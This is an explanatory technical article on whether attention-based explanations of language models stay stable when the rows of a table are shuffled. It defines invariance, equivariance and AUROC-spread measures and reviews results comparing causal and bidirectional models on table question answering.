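# Stability of attention-based explanations when irrelevant input order changes

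## What is an attention-based explanation, and why should order not matter to it?

A language model that answers a question about a table receives the table as a string of text. A mechanism called attention sets how much each piece of that text contributes to how the model processes every other piece. An attention-based explanation adds up these contributions for each item in the input, such as a table cell or a document in a list, and presents the total as that item's importance to the answer.

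Many such inputs have no meaningful order. A payroll holds the same facts whichever employee comes first, so we would expect each cell to keep its importance score when the rows are shuffled. Few researchers have checked whether this happens. Most of the direct evidence comes from a single stress test of four models in *From Table to Cell* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

### From a table to a string of tokens

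Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, use this small table as an illustration:

| Employee | Department | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Sales | 72000 |
| Bob | Engineering | 95000 |
| Carla | Finance | 83000 |

The question is what Bob earns, and the answer is 95000. A person goes down to Bob's row and across to the Salary column. The model has no grid to move around in. Software first writes the cells out one after another, usually row by row with a separator between cells:

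```
Employee | Department | Salary
Alice | Sales | 72000
Bob | Engineering | 95000
Carla | Finance | 83000
```

The line breaks here are characters in one long string. A program called a tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. "Bob" is probably one token, while 95000 may be two or five. *Towards Platonic Representation for Table Reasoning* (2026) describes the writing-out step as a function from tables to text, with special delimiters for rows and cells so that each token can later be traced to its cell.

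The same cells can also go into the string column by column. Ma and colleagues compared the two formats using three small models and synthetic tables of 256 cells, keeping the cells, question and answer the same within each pair. On tall tables (64 rows, 4 columns), accuracy was 42.3 to 54.0 percentage points higher with the row-by-row format, depending on the model. On wide tables (4 rows, 64 columns), it was 35.0 to 59.0 points higher with the column-by-column format, which placed each header beside its values.

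When one of the models read wide tables row by row, its output came from the correct row in 69.0% of cases but from the correct column in only 4.0%. In the string above, nothing next to 95000 marks it as a salary. The model has to match the third value to the third name in the header line, which gets hard with 64 columns. These results come from models of roughly three to four billion parameters on artificial data, so the gaps may not be the same size in larger models.

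### Attention weights, heads and layers

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a design built around attention. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). It multiplies the vector of token $i$ by three learned matrices to get a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. Loosely, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at this token, the key encodes what kind of information the token provides, and the value is the information itself.

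The attention weight is the share of its attention that token $i$ gives token $j$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The formula, called a softmax, turns match scores into positive shares that sum to 1. If three tokens match a query with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then mixes the three value vectors in those proportions and uses the mixture to update the vector of token $i$.

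Each attention head has its own set of the three matrices. Each layer of the model runs several heads in parallel, which allows for several different notions of relevance, as *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (2022) explains. The next layer then repeats the procedure on the updated vectors. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models in the stress test, has 36 layers. Two tokens therefore have a separate attention value for each head in each layer, and anyone who wants a single value has to decide how to combine them.

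After the first layer, the vector at the token "Bob" also contains information from other tokens. A high attention weight on "Bob" in layer 30 is therefore a high weight on that mixture, rather than on the word alone. This is one reason researchers dispute whether attention explains anything.

### Causal attention, bidirectional attention and position

In causal attention, also called left-to-right attention, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes how a mask enforces this by setting the match score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. Each later token then gets a weight of exactly zero. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, masking the last token leaves weights of 0.73 and 0.27 on the other two. Most chatbots run on models of this type, which write their answers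 one token at a time.

In bidirectional attention, every token can attend to every other token. BERT, which Google released in 2018, works this way. Diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds, usually do too. Kwok and colleagues measured attention within the plans that two models wrote for answering a question about a table. In LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, 39.9% of that attention went from a token to a later one. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the figure was 0.0%, because its causal mask blocks attention to later tokens.

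In the payroll example, a causal model therefore processes Alice's row without access to the other two rows, and Carla's row with access to both. Reversing the row order reverses this. If the question comes after the table, the model also processes every cell without access to the question. The answer can still draw on every row, because the model produces it from the last position in the string, which has access to everything before it. Row order changes how much context each row's tokens have incorporated by then.

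Order also affects a transformer through its positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's position. Transformers need this signal because the attention formula itself does not include position. With bidirectional attention and no positional information, "Bob manages Carla" and "Carla manages Bob" would be the same unordered set of three tokens. The original transformer added a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector, and later models use other schemes.

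Only part of this signal is useful for reading a table. A value's position within its row identifies 95000 as a salary, but the order of the rows doesn't help find Bob's pay. An ordinary language model gets both kinds of position from the same count of tokens along the string. Some models built for tables receive separate signals for a token's row and its column, as *Observatory* (2023), a study of how models represent relational tables, points out.

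### From token weights to cell scores

To get from tokens to cells, Kwok and colleagues take the attention weights at the position where the model is about to produce its next token, and sum them over each cell:

$$a^{(c)} = \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}(c)} \alpha^{(\tau)}$$

$\mathcal{T}(c)$ is the run of tokens that make up cell $c$, and $\alpha^{(\tau)}$ is the attention weight on token $\tau$, averaged over all heads in the last four layers. Header tokens count towards their column. Suppose the tokenizer splits 95000 into "95" and "000", with average weights of 0.03 and 0.02 (invented numbers). The cell's score is their sum, 0.05. Scoring the other eight data cells the same way gives a heat map of the table. If "Bob" and "95000" are brightest, the natural reading is that the model found the right row and took the salary from it.

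Other choices are possible at each step. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) also sum attention over the tokens of each cell, but they start from the tokens of the generated answer and use the middle layers. Neither method is obviously wrong, and the two could give different explanations of the same answer even with the rows in their original order. Summing also favours long cells. If a model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, a cell of five tokens would score five times as high as a cell of one.

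The scores tend to be small. In one example from Dong and colleagues, the highest-scoring cell in the table gets about 0.015 of the attention. The remainder goes to other cells and the rest of the prompt, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other cells' scores. Kwok and colleagues call cell-level attention an "inspectable, labelable proxy" for whether the model is using the intended evidence, and say it is not a complete causal explanation of the output.

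### Which reorderings are irrelevant

An irrelevant reordering changes the order of the input items without changing the correct answer. Whether a reordering is irrelevant depends on the question as well as the table. If Carla's row moves from the bottom of the payroll to the top, Bob still earns 95000, so the move is irrelevant to a question about his salary. But the same move changes the answer to "What is in the last row?" from Carla's record to Bob's.

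Dong and colleagues allow a table's data rows and columns to be put in any order, as long as the header row stays first and each header moves with its column. The small payroll table has 6 possible row orders and 6 possible column orders, so it has 36 versions that contain the same information. A table with eight data rows and eight columns has about 1.6 billion such versions.

Before running their tests, they removed the questions that depend on order. They searched for keywords such as "first", "last" and "top", and people then checked the hits. They removed 3.0% of the questions in WTQ, a benchmark about web tables, 0.6% in FeTaQA, which asks for free-form answers, and none in TATQA, a financial benchmark. A keyword search can miss questions such as "Who is listed below Bob?", which depends on order but contains none of those three words.

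Some questions seem to depend on row order but don't. Kwok and colleagues mention "What is the element before Cu?", which the model is meant to answer by sorting the table by atomic number. As long as that column is present, the rows can arrive in any order. Conversely, the order of a list of documents can matter even when it seems irrelevant. If a search engine ranked five retrieved articles by quality, shuffling them removes the information in that ranking.

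### What a shuffle can change

Position bias is a model's tendency to use or favour an item because of its position rather than its content. In a possible example from Kwok and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B was asked when the tennis event ends, given an Olympic schedule with the columns Event, Begin and End, in that order. It answered 12:30 p.m., but the correct time was 1:40 p.m. Kwok and colleagues think the model's attention went to the Begin times because they came first in the string. One wrong answer cannot establish that, since the model might have misread the question. Swapping the two time columns and asking again would test their explanation. Position is the cause if the model's attention moves to the End times, which would now come first, but not if it stays on the Begin times.

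After shuffling the table, we can compare three separate things with the original. The first is the answer, where we check whether the model still outputs 95000. The second is the explanation, meaning the score of each cell. We match cells by content, so Bob's salary is compared with Bob's salary even if it has moved. The third is how well the explanation agrees with human judgement. People mark in advance which cells the question requires, here "Bob" and "95000", and we check whether those cells still score higher than the others. This list of marked cells is called a relevance mask.

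An explanation can change when the rows are shuffled and still agree with the human marking. If "Bob" scores 0.01 and "95000" scores 0.05, and a shuffle swaps these scores while every other cell stays at 0.002, the explanation has changed. The two required cells still score higher than all the others, so by that check the agreement is as good as before. A stable explanation can also be uninformative. If a model's attention always concentrates on Alice's row, wherever that row is, its explanation is perfectly stable but useless as an account of Bob's salary. A correct answer doesn't guarantee stable scores either, since the model may output 95000 in all six row orders while the highest scores move between cells.

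We expect the scores to be stable because the evidence for Bob's salary is the same two cells in every order. If the scores change anyway, the model may have used different cells in the new order, in which case the explanation is accurate and the problem is in the model. Or the model may have reached its answer in the same way as before while the attention weights changed, in which case the explanation is misleading. We can't tell which happened from a shuffle alone.

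## How is the stability of an explanation measured?

We can calculate how similar the cell scores are before and after a shuffle. Or we can calculate how well the scores match the relevance mask in each ordering, and how much that match varies between orderings.

### Invariance and equivariance

The definitions come from Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*. Write $x$ for an input, $gx$ for the same input after a reordering $g$, and $e(x)$ for the explanation, a list of numbers. The explanation is invariant if reordering the input leaves it exactly as it was:

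$$e(gx) = e(x)$$

It is equivariant if it undergoes the same reordering as the input:

$$e(gx) = g\,e(x)$$

Whether an explanation should stay the same when the input is reordered depends on what its numbers refer to. Some methods explain an output by listing the training examples that influenced it most. That list should be invariant to shuffling the rows of an input table. A heat map assigns numbers to parts of the input, so when the parts move, the numbers should move with them.

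Suppose the three salary cells in the payroll, in the order Alice, Bob, Carla, score 0.004, 0.050 and 0.006, and Bob's row is then moved to the top. An equivariant explanation now gives 0.050, 0.004 and 0.006 from top to bottom, so Bob's salary keeps its score. An invariant explanation still gives 0.004, 0.050 and 0.006, which assigns the high score to Alice's salary because it is now in the middle row. Cell scores should therefore be equivariant rather than invariant.

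### Scoring how close an explanation comes

Few explanations are perfectly equivariant, so Crabbé and van der Schaar define a score for each property. If $G$ is the set of all allowed reorderings and $|G|$ is how many there are, the scores are:

$$\text{Inv}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s\big[e(gx),\, e(x)\big]$$

$$\text{Equiv}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s\big[e(gx),\, g\,e(x)\big]$$

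The function $s$ measures how similar two explanations are. For real-valued scores it is cosine similarity:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The similarity equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. Attention weights are never negative, so the lowest value for cell scores is 0, reached when no cell has a positive score in both lists. In the salary example, the similarity used in the equivariance score for that one reordering is 1 for the explanation that moves with Bob and 0.17 for the explanation that stays in the middle row.

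Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores. If a shuffle doubles the attention on every cell in the table, the similarity is still 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose it because scaling all the scores equally doesn't change the relative importance of any two items.

The sum also includes the original order, which always contributes a 1. This hardly matters among thousands of orderings, but in a set of five, four shuffles with an average similarity of 0.60 would produce a score of 0.68.

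A table with 20 rows has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ row orders, far too many to run. Crabbé and van der Schaar had the same problem with sets of more than $10^{32}$ reorderings, so they averaged over 50 random reorderings for each input. With 1,000 inputs, they calculate a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the overall average is off by more than 0.02.

That guarantee applies to the average over all inputs. For one table and five random orderings, the same inequality only limits the error to about 0.6 at 95% confidence, by our own calculation. This is a worst-case limit, so the typical error would be smaller. Still, a few shuffles per table can be enough to support a claim about hundreds of tables together but too few to support a claim about any one of them.

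### Applying the scores to a written-out table

Crabbé and van der Schaar assume the model is invariant, meaning its output is exactly the same for every reordering. Most of the models they tested have this property by design. One classifies film reviews by counting the words in each review, so word order cannot affect its output. If the explanation of such a model changes after a shuffle, the change must come from the explanation method.

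Language models are sensitive to row order, so they don't meet this assumption. We can still calculate the scores, as Crabbé and van der Schaar point out, but a score below 1 may then reflect a real change in the model's behavior.

Their definitions also require data with a fixed structure, such as a grid of pixels, a graph or a time series, which they write "precludes tabular data". Applying the scores to a table written out as text therefore extends their method.

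The extension works better on cells than on tokens. Rows usually differ in length, so after a shuffle the tenth token of the string may belong to a different column as well as a different row. If we first sum the attention over each cell, every row shuffle only reorders the list of cell scores, as the equivariance score requires.

### The AUROC spread

Kwok and colleagues measured stability in a different way, using the relevance mask. Their procedure for one table and question has five steps:

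1. Keep the original row order and shuffle the rows to make four more orderings.
2. Move the relevance mask with the rows, so that the mark on Bob's salary stays on Bob's salary.
3. Run the model on each ordering and compute the cell scores.
4. Compute the AUROC for each ordering. This is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant cell scores above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. A value of 1 means that every relevant cell scores above every irrelevant one, and 0.5 is chance.
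5. Take the standard deviation of the AUROCs. This is the AUROC spread, written $\sigma_{\text{AUROC}}$.

They did this for the first 50 questions from each of eight benchmarks, and gave all four models the same shuffles of each table. Annotators had marked the relevant cells by hand for 100 of the collection's 1,600 questions. GPT-5 proposed masks for the other 1,500, and annotators reviewed them. A mistake in a mask stays the same in every ordering, but it can still raise or lower the spread, because the wrongly marked cell's score changes in its own way from one ordering to the next.

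Here is an example with the payroll reduced to names and salaries, which leaves six data cells. The question is what Bob earns, so two cells are relevant. All the scores are invented.

| Cell | Relevant | Order 1: Alice, Bob, Carla | Order 2: Carla, Alice, Bob | Order 3: Bob, Alice, Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | no | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 72000 | no | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Bob | yes | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
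| 95000 | yes | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Carla | no | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 83000 | no | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.030 |
| **AUROC** | | **1.00** | **0.75** | **0.50** |

Two relevant and four irrelevant cells make eight pairs. In Order 1, the relevant cell scores higher in all eight pairs. In Order 2, "95000" scores higher than all four irrelevant cells but "Bob" scores higher than only two, so the AUROC is 6/8. In Order 3, "95000" scores higher than three and "Bob" scores higher than one, so the AUROC is 4/8.

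The mean of the three AUROCs is 0.75, and the spread is:

$$\sigma_{\text{AUROC}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25^2 + 0^2 + (-0.25)^2}{3}} \approx 0.20$$

The calculation here uses the population formula, which divides by the number of orderings. The sample formula divides by one less and gives 0.25. With five orderings, the sample formula's result is 12% larger. Kwok and colleagues do not specify which formula they used. The choice matters when comparing their figures with those from other studies, but not when comparing their four models with each other, provided they used one formula throughout.

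### Changes that the spread misses

Suppose a fourth ordering, Alice, Carla, Bob, produces these scores:

| Cell | Order 1 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 72000 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Bob | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 95000 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Carla | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| 83000 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| **AUROC** | **1.00** | **1.00** |

In both orders, "Bob" and "95000" score above the other four cells, so both AUROCs are 1 and the spread over these two orders is zero. But the heat maps look quite different. In Order 1, two thirds of the attention on these six cells goes to "95000", Bob's salary. In Order 4, most of it goes to the three names, and "Alice" scores almost as high as "95000". Someone reading the Order 1 map would conclude that the model had retrieved Bob's salary, while the Order 4 map suggests that it was still identifying the right employee.

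The spread can also be zero when attention depends only on position. Suppose the question asks for the total payroll, so all three salary cells are relevant, and a model gives each position in the table a fixed score regardless of what the cell contains. After any row shuffle, the salary column still occupies the same three positions and the mask still covers all of them, so the AUROC is the same in every ordering.

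An equivariance score would usually detect this, because each employee's score changes when the row moves. Kwok and colleagues used masks for both single lookups and questions that combine several cells, so the problem could affect some of their data.

### How much spread would chance produce?

A spread of 0.20 is hard to interpret without knowing what spread a meaningless explanation would produce. Kwok and colleagues give no such baseline, so we calculate one here using a standard result about ranks.

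Suppose a table has $r$ relevant and $s$ irrelevant cells, and each ordering assigns fresh random scores with no ties. Rank all $N = r + s$ cells from lowest to highest. The relevant cells then hold $r$ ranks drawn at random from the numbers 1 to $N$. A single random rank has variance $(N^2-1)/12$. Since no two cells can share a rank, the sum of the $r$ ranks has variance:

$$r \cdot \frac{N^2-1}{12} \cdot \frac{N-r}{N-1} = \frac{rs(N+1)}{12}$$

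The number of pairs that the relevant cells win is this rank sum minus a constant. The AUROC is that number divided by the total number of pairs, $rs$. Dividing the variance by $(rs)^2$ gives:

$$\text{Var}(\text{AUROC}) = \frac{r+s+1}{12rs}$$

The square root is the spread we would expect from random scores over many orderings:

| Cells in table | Relevant cells | Spread from random scores |
|---|---|---|
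| 6 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.29 |

With only a few orderings, the population formula gives slightly lower values on average. For five relevant cells out of fifty and five orderings, random scores typically give a spread of about 0.12 rather than 0.14. For the six-cell payroll and three orderings, the spread is about 0.22 rather than 0.27. The worked example's spread of 0.20 is therefore close to what random scores would produce, even though its average AUROC of 0.75 looks respectable.

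Small tables give large spreads because they contain few pairs. In the six-cell payroll, reversing one pair changes the AUROC by 1/8, or 0.125. With five relevant cells out of fifty, there are 225 pairs, so reversing one changes the AUROC by only 0.004. If only one cell is relevant, the AUROC depends entirely on that cell's rank, and the spread from random scores never falls below 0.29, however large the table is.

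This makes it risky to compare spreads between benchmarks. A benchmark with small tables, or with many single-cell lookups, could have larger spreads for every model. Comparing several models on the same tables avoids this problem, but the absolute values are still hard to judge. Kwok and colleagues report median spreads between 0.046 and 0.123, and random scores could produce a spread of 0.12 on a table of fifty cells.

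A strong position bias can produce a larger spread than random scores do, so the random figure isn't an upper limit either. Suppose a model always scores the last row highest, the middle row second and the first row lowest. The AUROC for the question about Bob's salary is then 1 when his row is last, 0.5 when it is in the middle and 0 when it is first. The spread over all six row orders is 0.41, compared with 0.27 for random scores.

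The average AUROC also limits the spread. If the average is 0.95, for example, the spread cannot exceed 0.22, because no single AUROC can be higher than 1. Kwok and colleagues describe the average and the spread as independent properties, which is reasonable for averages in the middle of the scale.

### Cosine similarity, rank correlation and top-k overlap

Cosine similarity, rank correlation and top-k overlap all compare two explanations without a relevance mask. Rank correlation (here Spearman's version) compares the order of the cells from highest to lowest score. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. With $n$ cells and no ties, the formula is:

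$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the change in the rank of cell $i$. Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring cells that two explanations have in common.

Here is how Orders 2 and 4 compare with Order 1 in the invented payroll example, with each cell matched to itself:

| Compared with Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in AUROC | −0.25 | 0 |
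| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Rank correlation | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Order 2 has almost the same explanation as Order 1 by cosine similarity, and Order 4 has a very different one. The AUROC suggests the opposite. In Order 2, "95000" keeps its score of 0.050, which is so much larger than the other scores that it largely determines the cosine similarity. "Bob" drops from second place to fourth, behind "Carla" and "Alice", but this barely changes the cosine similarity.

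Cosine similarity can also be high by chance when scores cannot be negative. Two long lists of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75, so a result of 0.75 may be no better than chance. Attention scores aren't spread evenly, so their chance level would need a separate estimate.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also show pairs of image heat maps that they describe as looking qualitatively different, even though the maps' cosine similarities are between 0.66 and 0.72 and the model's prediction had hardly changed.

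Rank correlation has the opposite weakness, because it weights changes among unimportant cells as heavily as changes at the top. In a table of 200 cells where most scores are close to zero, tiny fluctuations can rearrange most of the ranking and make the correlation low, even if the five highest-scoring cells stay the same.

Top-k overlap avoids this by ignoring everything below the cut-off, but the result depends on the choice of $k$. Orders 1 and 4 have the same top two cells, but "95000" ranks first in one and "Bob" in the other, so the top-2 overlap is perfect and the top-1 overlap is zero. The overlap expected by chance also falls as the table grows. Random scores give an average top-2 overlap of 0.33 with six cells and 0.04 with fifty.

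Top-k overlap is probably the closest match to what people notice when they read a heat map by looking at its brightest cells. The AUROC spread is more useful for judging whether the explanation keeps pointing to the right evidence, but it requires people to mark that evidence first. I would want at least one measure of each type before calling an explanation stable.

### Earlier tests with small changes of wording

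Researchers were concerned about unstable attention before anyone tested it with shuffled tables. In *SEAT*, for example, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied BERT and recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. A classifier rated the review "This film is just plain horrible" as negative with 99.9% confidence. When they replaced "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible", the rating changed to positive with 59.2% confidence, and the classifier's attention heat map also changed.

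Wiegreffe and Pinter found in 2019 that the starting values used in training can affect a model's attention. Two copies trained from different values could have different attention patterns for the same input.

Hu and colleagues proposed a replacement for ordinary attention and required it to have a large top-k overlap with the original. They defined the replacement as stable if adding a little noise to its attention weights hardly changes the model's output. The AUROC spread instead measures how changing the input affects the attention, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

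Replacing a word with a synonym also differs from a shuffle because it changes the words rather than their order. The output also changed in the film review example, so the new heat map may have been accurate.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether explanations that are stable under small input changes are also stable under reordering. They measured the first with sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation that a tiny change to the input values can cause, and the second with the equivariance score. They used 1,000 heartbeat recordings, which they reordered by shifting them in time. Explanations with higher sensitivity tended to have lower equivariance scores, with correlations between −0.23 and −0.62 depending on the explanation method. They concluded that neither measure can replace the other.

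### Choices that alter the result

Each of these measures starts from a set of cell scores, and researchers have to make several decisions to produce those scores. These decisions can change the spread for the same model and table.

Measuring stability requires choosing which layers to take attention from. In a separate test, Kwok and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B an image of the table and recorded where attention from the last token of the prompt went in every layer, not only the last four, which they used for cell scores. In the first seven layers, 38 to 52% of the attention went to the question. In the remaining layers, 70 to 91% went to the system text and the standard formatting around the prompt. These percentages may not carry over to tables written as text, but they make it likely that an explanation taken from layer 5 would behave differently from one taken from layer 30.

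Averaging attention over heads can hide instability. If a shuffle moves one head's attention from Bob's row to Alice's and another's from Alice's row to Bob's, the average can stay the same. Measuring each head separately would reveal both changes, but it would produce many more numbers, with no obvious way to choose between them.

The measurement also depends on the query position, the token whose attention we record. As described earlier, Kwok and colleagues chose different positions from Dong and colleagues. With a diffusion language model, researchers must also choose a round of generation. A comparison between a diffusion model and a left-to-right model therefore depends partly on how well those choices match.

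The way headers are scored also affects the measured spread. A header's score can be divided equally among the cells below it. Suppose the "Salary" header scores 0.030 in each of the first three payroll orders, so each of the three salary cells gains 0.010. The AUROCs change from 1.00, 0.75 and 0.50 to 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50, because the irrelevant salaries now outrank "Bob" more often. Although the model hasn't changed, the spread of the AUROCs falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

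The number of orderings tested determines how precisely the spread is measured. A three-row table has only six row orders, so five orderings cover nearly all of them. For a longer table, five is a small sample, and a standard deviation calculated from five values has a typical error of about 35% if the values are roughly normally distributed. A measured spread of 0.12 for one table could easily be 0.08 or 0.16 with different shuffles. Averaging over hundreds of tables removes most of this error, but it can't show the effect of reorderings that were never tested, such as changes in column order, which Kwok and colleagues left fixed.

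Long tables may not fit within a model's input limit. Kwok and colleagues limited the input to 2,048 tokens and dropped any table with fewer than three valid orderings, which left 319 of 400 tables for all four models. The 81 dropped tables were probably longer than average, so the results may apply mainly to shorter tables.

A length limit can also distort the results for tables that remain in the test. When a table is too long, truncation removes the last rows, which differ between orderings. If an ordering counts as valid only when the relevant rows survive truncation, the test discards orderings that place those rows late. The measured spread would then leave out some of the positions where attention might have changed most.

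## Do bidirectional models give more stable attention than left-to-right models?

Kwok and colleagues ran their row-shuffle test on one left-to-right model and three bidirectional ones. LLaDA and ModernBERT, which had bidirectional attention throughout their training, had much smaller AUROC spreads than the left-to-right model. DiffuLLaMA, which started as a left-to-right model and switched to bidirectional attention later, had the same median spread as the left-to-right model. Kwok and colleagues conclude that attention is stable only if a model trains with bidirectional attention from the start. The differences in spread look real, but I don't think comparing four such different models can establish the cause.

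### The models and the tables

| Model | Parameters | Training | Attention in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 billion | Predicting the next token | Causal |
| DiffuLLaMA-7B | 7 billion | Predicting the next token, then diffusion | Bidirectional |
| LLaDA-8B | 8 billion | Diffusion from the start | Bidirectional |
| ModernBERT-base | 149 million | Filling in masked tokens | Bidirectional |

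DiffuLLaMA is LLaMA-2-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, with further training by the diffusion method. It is a useful control because if bidirectional attention at inference were enough for stability, DiffuLLaMA should be about as stable as LLaDA. ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT, is roughly one-fiftieth the size of the others.

Qwen3-VL-8B can also process images, but every model in this test received the table as text. Its text-only counterpart, Qwen3-8B, had almost the same mean AUROC (0.623 against 0.628), so image support probably matters little here.

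The tables came from eight benchmarks. In six (WTQ, TAT-QA, HiTab, TabMWP, MMQA and FeTaQA), the task is to answer a question about a table, and in the other two (TabFact and InfoTabs), it is to judge whether a statement about a table is true. The shuffle results cover the 319 records (each a table with one question or statement) that had enough usable orderings in all four models.

### How reliable are the relevance masks?

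The AUROC depends on which cells count as relevant. For the 100 handmade masks, annotators marked the smallest set of cells that a correct line of reasoning must use, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Their agreement with each other, measured by intersection over union (IoU, the number of cells in both masks divided by the number in either), was above 0.90 on a subset reserved for checking.

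Kwok and colleagues then compared five GPT models on 20 of these hand-marked examples and chose GPT-5 to propose the remaining masks. On average, GPT-5 found 85% of the cells that people had marked, and people had marked 94% of the cells it proposed. Reviewers rejected proposals with an IoU below 0.70. This threshold is fairly loose, since a mask with seven of the ten cells a question needs, and no others, would pass with an IoU of exactly 0.70.

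In a separate experiment, GPT-5 labelled the cells again, and Kwok and colleagues compared its labels with the finished masks using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.68 overall, 0.83 on WTQ and only 0.42 on InfoTabs. The low agreement on InfoTabs casts doubt on its masks, since GPT-5 had proposed most of the masks itself.

### Which attention weights went into the scores?

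Kwok and colleagues specify the layers and the query position only for Qwen3-VL-8B, where they used the last four layers and the last token of the prompt. For the other three models, they write only that the shuffle test used the same procedure as their main AUROC comparison.

This gap is serious because a bidirectional model may have no equivalent of Qwen's last token. ModernBERT fills in blanks anywhere in a text and never produces a "next" token. One could take its attention from a blank added after the question, from a special token at the start of the input, or from the words of the question. The caption of one example heat map comparing LLaDA with Qwen3-VL-8B mentions "question-cell attention", so Kwok and colleagues may have used the question's words for at least some results.

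LLaDA writes its answer into a row of masked slots. The first slot is the natural place to measure attention, but its contents and attention change from one round of generation to the next. *Dream 7B* (2025) describes a later diffusion model that, like DiffuLLaMA, was converted from a left-to-right model. In Dream, the vector at each position still predicts the token at the following position. Dream builds on DiffuLLaMA's method, so DiffuLLaMA probably works the same way. If so, the last token of the prompt predicts the first token of the answer in DiffuLLaMA, as it does in Qwen, while in LLaDA a masked slot predicts its own content.

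Averaging attention over a dozen question words would smooth out variation that a single token shows. If the scores for LLaDA and ModernBERT came from such an average and Qwen's came from one token, part of the difference in stability would come from how attention was measured. We can't check this from the published description.

### Results

| | Qwen3-VL-8B | DiffuLLaMA-7B | LLaDA-8B | ModernBERT |
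|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.628 | 0.639 | 0.677 | 0.569 |
| Median spread | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.074 | 0.046 |
| Mean spread | 0.125 | 0.132 | 0.086 | 0.055 |
| 90th percentile of spread | 0.238 | 0.248 | 0.166 | 0.105 |
| Mean gap between highest and lowest AUROC | 0.311 | 0.327 | 0.212 | 0.139 |
| p-value against Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 0.48 | 1.8 × 10⁻²³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

The mean AUROCs cover all 1,600 questions, and the other rows come from the shuffle test. LLaDA's median spread is 40.2% lower than Qwen's, and ModernBERT's is 62.6% lower.

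The gap between a table's highest and lowest AUROC averages 0.311 for Qwen3-VL-8B. A table with that gap could have an AUROC of 0.78 in one row order and 0.47 in another. Someone who saw only the first heat map would think the model had found roughly the right cells, while the second would be no better than chance. With LLaDA's average gap, the two values might be 0.78 and 0.57.

Kwok and colleagues probably used the sample formula for standard deviation. For five roughly normal values, the gap between the highest and lowest is on average about 2.5 times the standard deviation under the sample formula and 2.8 times under the population formula. The gap is close to 2.5 standard deviations for all four models.

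We can roughly compare these spreads with chance. The 1,600 annotated tables, some of them excerpts, have 48 cells on average. If five of 48 cells are relevant, random scores would typically give a spread of about 0.13 over five orderings. The spreads for Qwen3-VL-8B and DiffuLLaMA are close to that, although their mean AUROCs show that their scores aren't random. LLaDA's spread is well below it, and ModernBERT's is about a third of it. The true chance level depends on how many cells are relevant in each tested table, which Kwok and colleagues don't report.

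The p-values come from a paired Wilcoxon test, which takes the difference between two models' spreads on each record, ranks these differences by size, and checks whether the larger ones tend to favour the same model. The tiny p-values for LLaDA and ModernBERT practically rule out chance in the choice of records.

The test found no difference between DiffuLLaMA and Qwen3-VL-8B (p = 0.48), though this doesn't prove that they are equal. Judging by how much the spreads vary, I estimate that 319 pairs are enough to detect an average difference of around 0.015. LLaDA's advantage over Qwen is 0.039, so if DiffuLLaMA had the same advantage, the test would almost certainly have detected it.

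### Results on each benchmark

Here are the mean spreads on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B | DiffuLLaMA-7B | LLaDA-8B | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTQ | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.064 | 0.042 |
| TAT-QA | 0.106 | 0.073 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| HiTab | 0.167 | 0.154 | 0.121 | 0.061 |
| TabMWP | 0.221 | 0.198 | 0.120 | 0.069 |
| MMQA | 0.134 | 0.158 | 0.089 | 0.048 |
| InfoTabs | 0.173 | 0.215 | 0.126 | 0.105 |
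| TabFact | 0.091 | 0.098 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| FeTaQA | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.092 | 0.047 |

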